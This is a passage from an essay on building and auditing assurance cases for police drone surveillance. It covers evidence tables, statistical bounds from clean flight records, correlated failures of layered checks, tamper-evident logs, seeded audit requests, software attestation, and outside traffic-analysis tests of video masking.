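| The drone stays out of mapped closed zones in winds up to 8 metres per second | Proof of the boundary test, flight tests in wind, measured position error | An outdated map or a jammed GPS signal | Aviation authority or test laboratory |
| Every launch matches an open emergency call by address and time | Test requests with mismatched details; a comparison of launches with calls | Launches by hand, or a wrong address in the call itself | Auditor with dispatch records |
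| Within 100 metres, the camera masks every garden outside the permitted three in at least 99.9% of frames | Test flights over volunteers, in wind and at night | Misses that cluster, so that one person stays visible for several seconds | Independent laboratory |
| The department erases each recording within 21 days unless a named officer preserves it for a case | Search of servers, backups and exported files | An exception so broad that it covers most recordings | Auditor with access to every system |
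| Nobody outside the department receives a recording without a case number that matches the request | Random sample compared with case files | A real case number from an unrelated investigation | Reviewer from outside both agencies |
| For at least 95% of launches, an independent lawyer agrees with the supervisor's recorded reasons | Blind review of a random sample | The lawyer sees only the facts that the supervisor wrote down | Lawyer appointed by the council |

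The claim about launches shows how a case should develop. The department might begin with a log in which every flight matches a call. A critic objects that manual launches don't appear in the log, which is an undercutting defeater. An auditor then compares the log with the drone's motor hours and finds 12 extra flights, which is a rebutting defeater. The department can disable manual launches and start collecting evidence again, or it can restrict its claim to launches through the dispatch software. The narrower claim would be true, but it would exclude the flights that residents have most reason to worry about.

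None of the six claims establishes that a flight was necessary and proportionate. The lawyer's review comes closest, but it measures one lawyer's agreement with one supervisor, and a court might disagree with both. The department should state this limit at the top of its case, where a council member will see it.

Combining claims also reduces confidence. If the department is 95% sure of each of the six claims, it could be as little as 70% sure that all of them are true, because six doubts of 5% can add up to 30%.

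### What 30,000 clean flights would establish

Suppose a programme has flown *n* times without a violation. If the flights are independent and each has a probability *p* of a violation, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest violation rate compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. This rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

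To support a claim of fewer than one violation in 10,000 flights, a department therefore needs about 30,000 flights without one. KTVU's *Growing privacy concerns over SFPD drone program* (2026) reports that San Francisco's police launch drones about 700 times a month, almost three times the previous year's rate. They would need 43 months to collect this evidence at the current rate, and would have needed about ten years at the previous one. A single violation would raise the requirement to about 47,000 flights, or 68 months. At 700 flights a month, even a programme with a rate of exactly one in 10,000 would have a violation about every 14 months.

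The calculation also assumes that someone would detect every violation, that the flights represent future ones, and that the software stays the same. The bound becomes much weaker when these assumptions fail:

| What happened over 30,000 flights | Violation rate the record can rule out |
|---|---|
| No violations, and reviewers would have caught any | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| One violation, and reviewers would have caught any others | Above 1 in 6,300 |
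| No violations found, but reviewers catch only a quarter | Above 1 in 2,500 |
| No violations, but only 300 flights raised a difficult legal question | Above 1 in 100, for difficult flights |
| No violations, but the software changes every month, so only the last 700 flights count | Above 1 in 230 |

Undetected violations are the most serious problem for surveillance. Unlike a crash, an unlawful recording may go unnoticed because it can look exactly like a lawful one. If reviewers can't recognise any violations, even a million flights with no reported violations provide no evidence of compliance. A city can secretly add invented violations to the records to estimate what share reviewers catch. If they catch 10 out of 40, the estimated detection rate is 25%, but the true rate is probably between 13% and 41%.

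The line about difficult flights covers performance that an average over all flights can hide. Most police flights may be routine responses to obvious emergencies, and the department can fly thousands of them without learning how its system handles a protest or a dispute between neighbours. It would learn more about such difficult flights from a few hundred deliberately difficult test cases than from several years of normal use.

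Earlier evidence can still be useful after a software update. An update that changes only the colours on the operator's screen shouldn't affect the geofence, and engineers can rerun a formal proof on the new version. But somebody has to show that the change was harmless. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a program that judged test results and had worked well on an earlier version of a system. Once the system's requirements had changed, that record was no evidence about the changed parts.

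### Why three checks may be little better than one

Vendors often describe layers of protection as if their miss rates could be multiplied together. If three independent checks each miss 5% of unlawful requests, all three will miss 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 of them, or one in 8,000.

Suppose instead that a tenth of each check's misses have a common cause that defeats all three checks. That cause then affects 0.5% of unlawful requests. Each check also misses another 4.5% independently, so about one unlawful request in 11,000 would get past all three that way. In total, the checks would miss about 0.51% of unlawful requests, or one in 200, which is about 40 times as many as if all their misses were independent.

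A fourth check with the same weakness would barely change this figure, because the shared misses would get past it too. Reducing the shared portion from a tenth of the misses to a hundredth would improve the figure to about one in 1,600. The department should therefore pay to remove the common cause before it buys another check.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification, working separately, and the researchers ran each program on a million random inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than independence would predict. Programmers who work separately can still make mistakes on the same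 difficult part of a problem.

The figure of a tenth for the overlap between legal checks is invented, and Knight and Leveson's result doesn't establish it. Unlike their programs, which all did the same job, the layers on Alder Street do different jobs, so a repeated coding mistake is less likely. But the layers share their inputs, which may be worse, because one wrong address affects them all. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists other dependencies that duplicated parts can share, including software, communications, calibration and power. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) recommends that engineers never assume independence and that they base their estimates of overlap on experiments where possible.

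Multiplying the error rates of several checks gives the correct combined rate only if the checks fail independently. Designers are strongly tempted to assume independence when the checks use machine learning, because a single model rarely meets a strict safety target. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) reports that models for common classification tasks generally get between one input in 10 and one in 1,000 wrong, even after developers have taken many standard precautions. The strictest level in industrial safety standards allows a safety function to fail between one time in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Stacking three classifiers and multiplying their error rates can appear to close this gap, but the result is wrong if all three look at the same dark, blurred image, because the poor image can make them fail together.

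An auditor can test the overlap fairly easily by sending the same unlawful requests to every check and counting how many get past them all. If none of 600 requests does, the auditor can rule out a rate above one in 200. Ruling out a rate above one in 8,000 would take 24,000 requests. That many is only practical if a computer generates them, and someone then has to show that they resemble real requests.

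### Evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's word

Most of this evidence comes from the police or the vendor, who both benefit if the case succeeds. A city can rely on them less, starting with the log. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry makes the later hashes wrong. The department could hide the change by recalculating those hashes, but if it sends the latest hash to the city clerk every night, the recalculated hashes won't match the clerk's copy.

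The log should include refusals. Without them, nobody can work out what share of forbidden requests the system stops, as with Flock's search filter. Refusals can also reveal officers who are learning how to get past the check. If the system refuses a flight to an address, then approves it a minute later when the officer enters a different reason, an auditor should speak to the officer.

Hashes can't reveal a flight that nobody logged, so the city also needs a separate record of flights. Receivers on public buildings could pick up the drones' Remote ID broadcasts, unless a drone is exempt or its transmitter is off. The auditor could compare the log with these broadcasts and with the drones' motor hours and battery cycles.

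An outside auditor can test the check itself by mixing invented ("seeded") requests with real ones, without telling the officers or the vendor which are which. If the system approves a seeded request, it stops before the motors start. Some seeded requests should be lawful, because otherwise a system that refused everything would get a perfect score. The auditor also needs new requests each time, or the vendor may adjust the software to pass the old ones. If the system refuses all 300 unlawful requests in a test, its miss rate for requests of that kind is below 1%, at 95% confidence. The test can't measure how the system handles kinds of misuse the auditor didn't think of.

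Software attestation connects these results to the drones actually flying. When a drone starts, a secure chip hashes its software and signs the hash, which the auditor compares with that of the tested version. This would reveal an update like the one that removed DJI's geofence. The hash should also cover settings such as sharing permissions and retention periods. The vendor's servers need their own attestation because part of the check may run there. Attestation identifies the software but gives no evidence that it is correct, and it requires trusting the chip's maker.

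For other claims, a person has to read the records. The auditor should choose which flights to examine, and only after the department has sent the log's latest hash to the clerk, so that nobody can alter the records of those flights undetected. The auditor also needs the video, the dispatch record and the case file for each flight. At 20 minutes a flight, a sample of 300 would take 100 hours. If the auditor could recognise no violations in the sample, this would support a rate below 1%. The same support for a rate below one in 10,000 would take 10,000 hours, or about five people working full time for a year. Claims that depend on human judgment will therefore usually have much weaker statistical support than claims about geofences, and vendors should report them separately.

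Outsiders can gather one kind of evidence without the department's help. Ben Nassi and colleagues showed in *Drones' Cryptanalysis* (2019) how to tell whether a drone's encrypted video stream shows a particular target, without decrypting it. Video compression mostly sends the changes between frames, so a changing scene produces more data than a still one. The researchers made a light at the target flicker in a known rhythm and measured how much radio traffic the drone sent. If the traffic rose and fell in the same rhythm, the camera was pointing at the target.

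A neighbour on Alder Street could use this to test the department's claim about masking. If the drone masks her garden before it compresses the video, a light flickering there shouldn't affect the drone's traffic. If the flicker's rhythm shows up in the traffic anyway, she has a rebutting defeater that doesn't depend on anyone's log. If it doesn't, she learns less, because the drone may be recording on board without streaming, or padding its traffic to a constant rate. The method was demonstrated on consumer drones that stream over Wi-Fi, and a police drone on a mobile network would be harder to monitor. She would also have to know the drone was coming and have her light ready.
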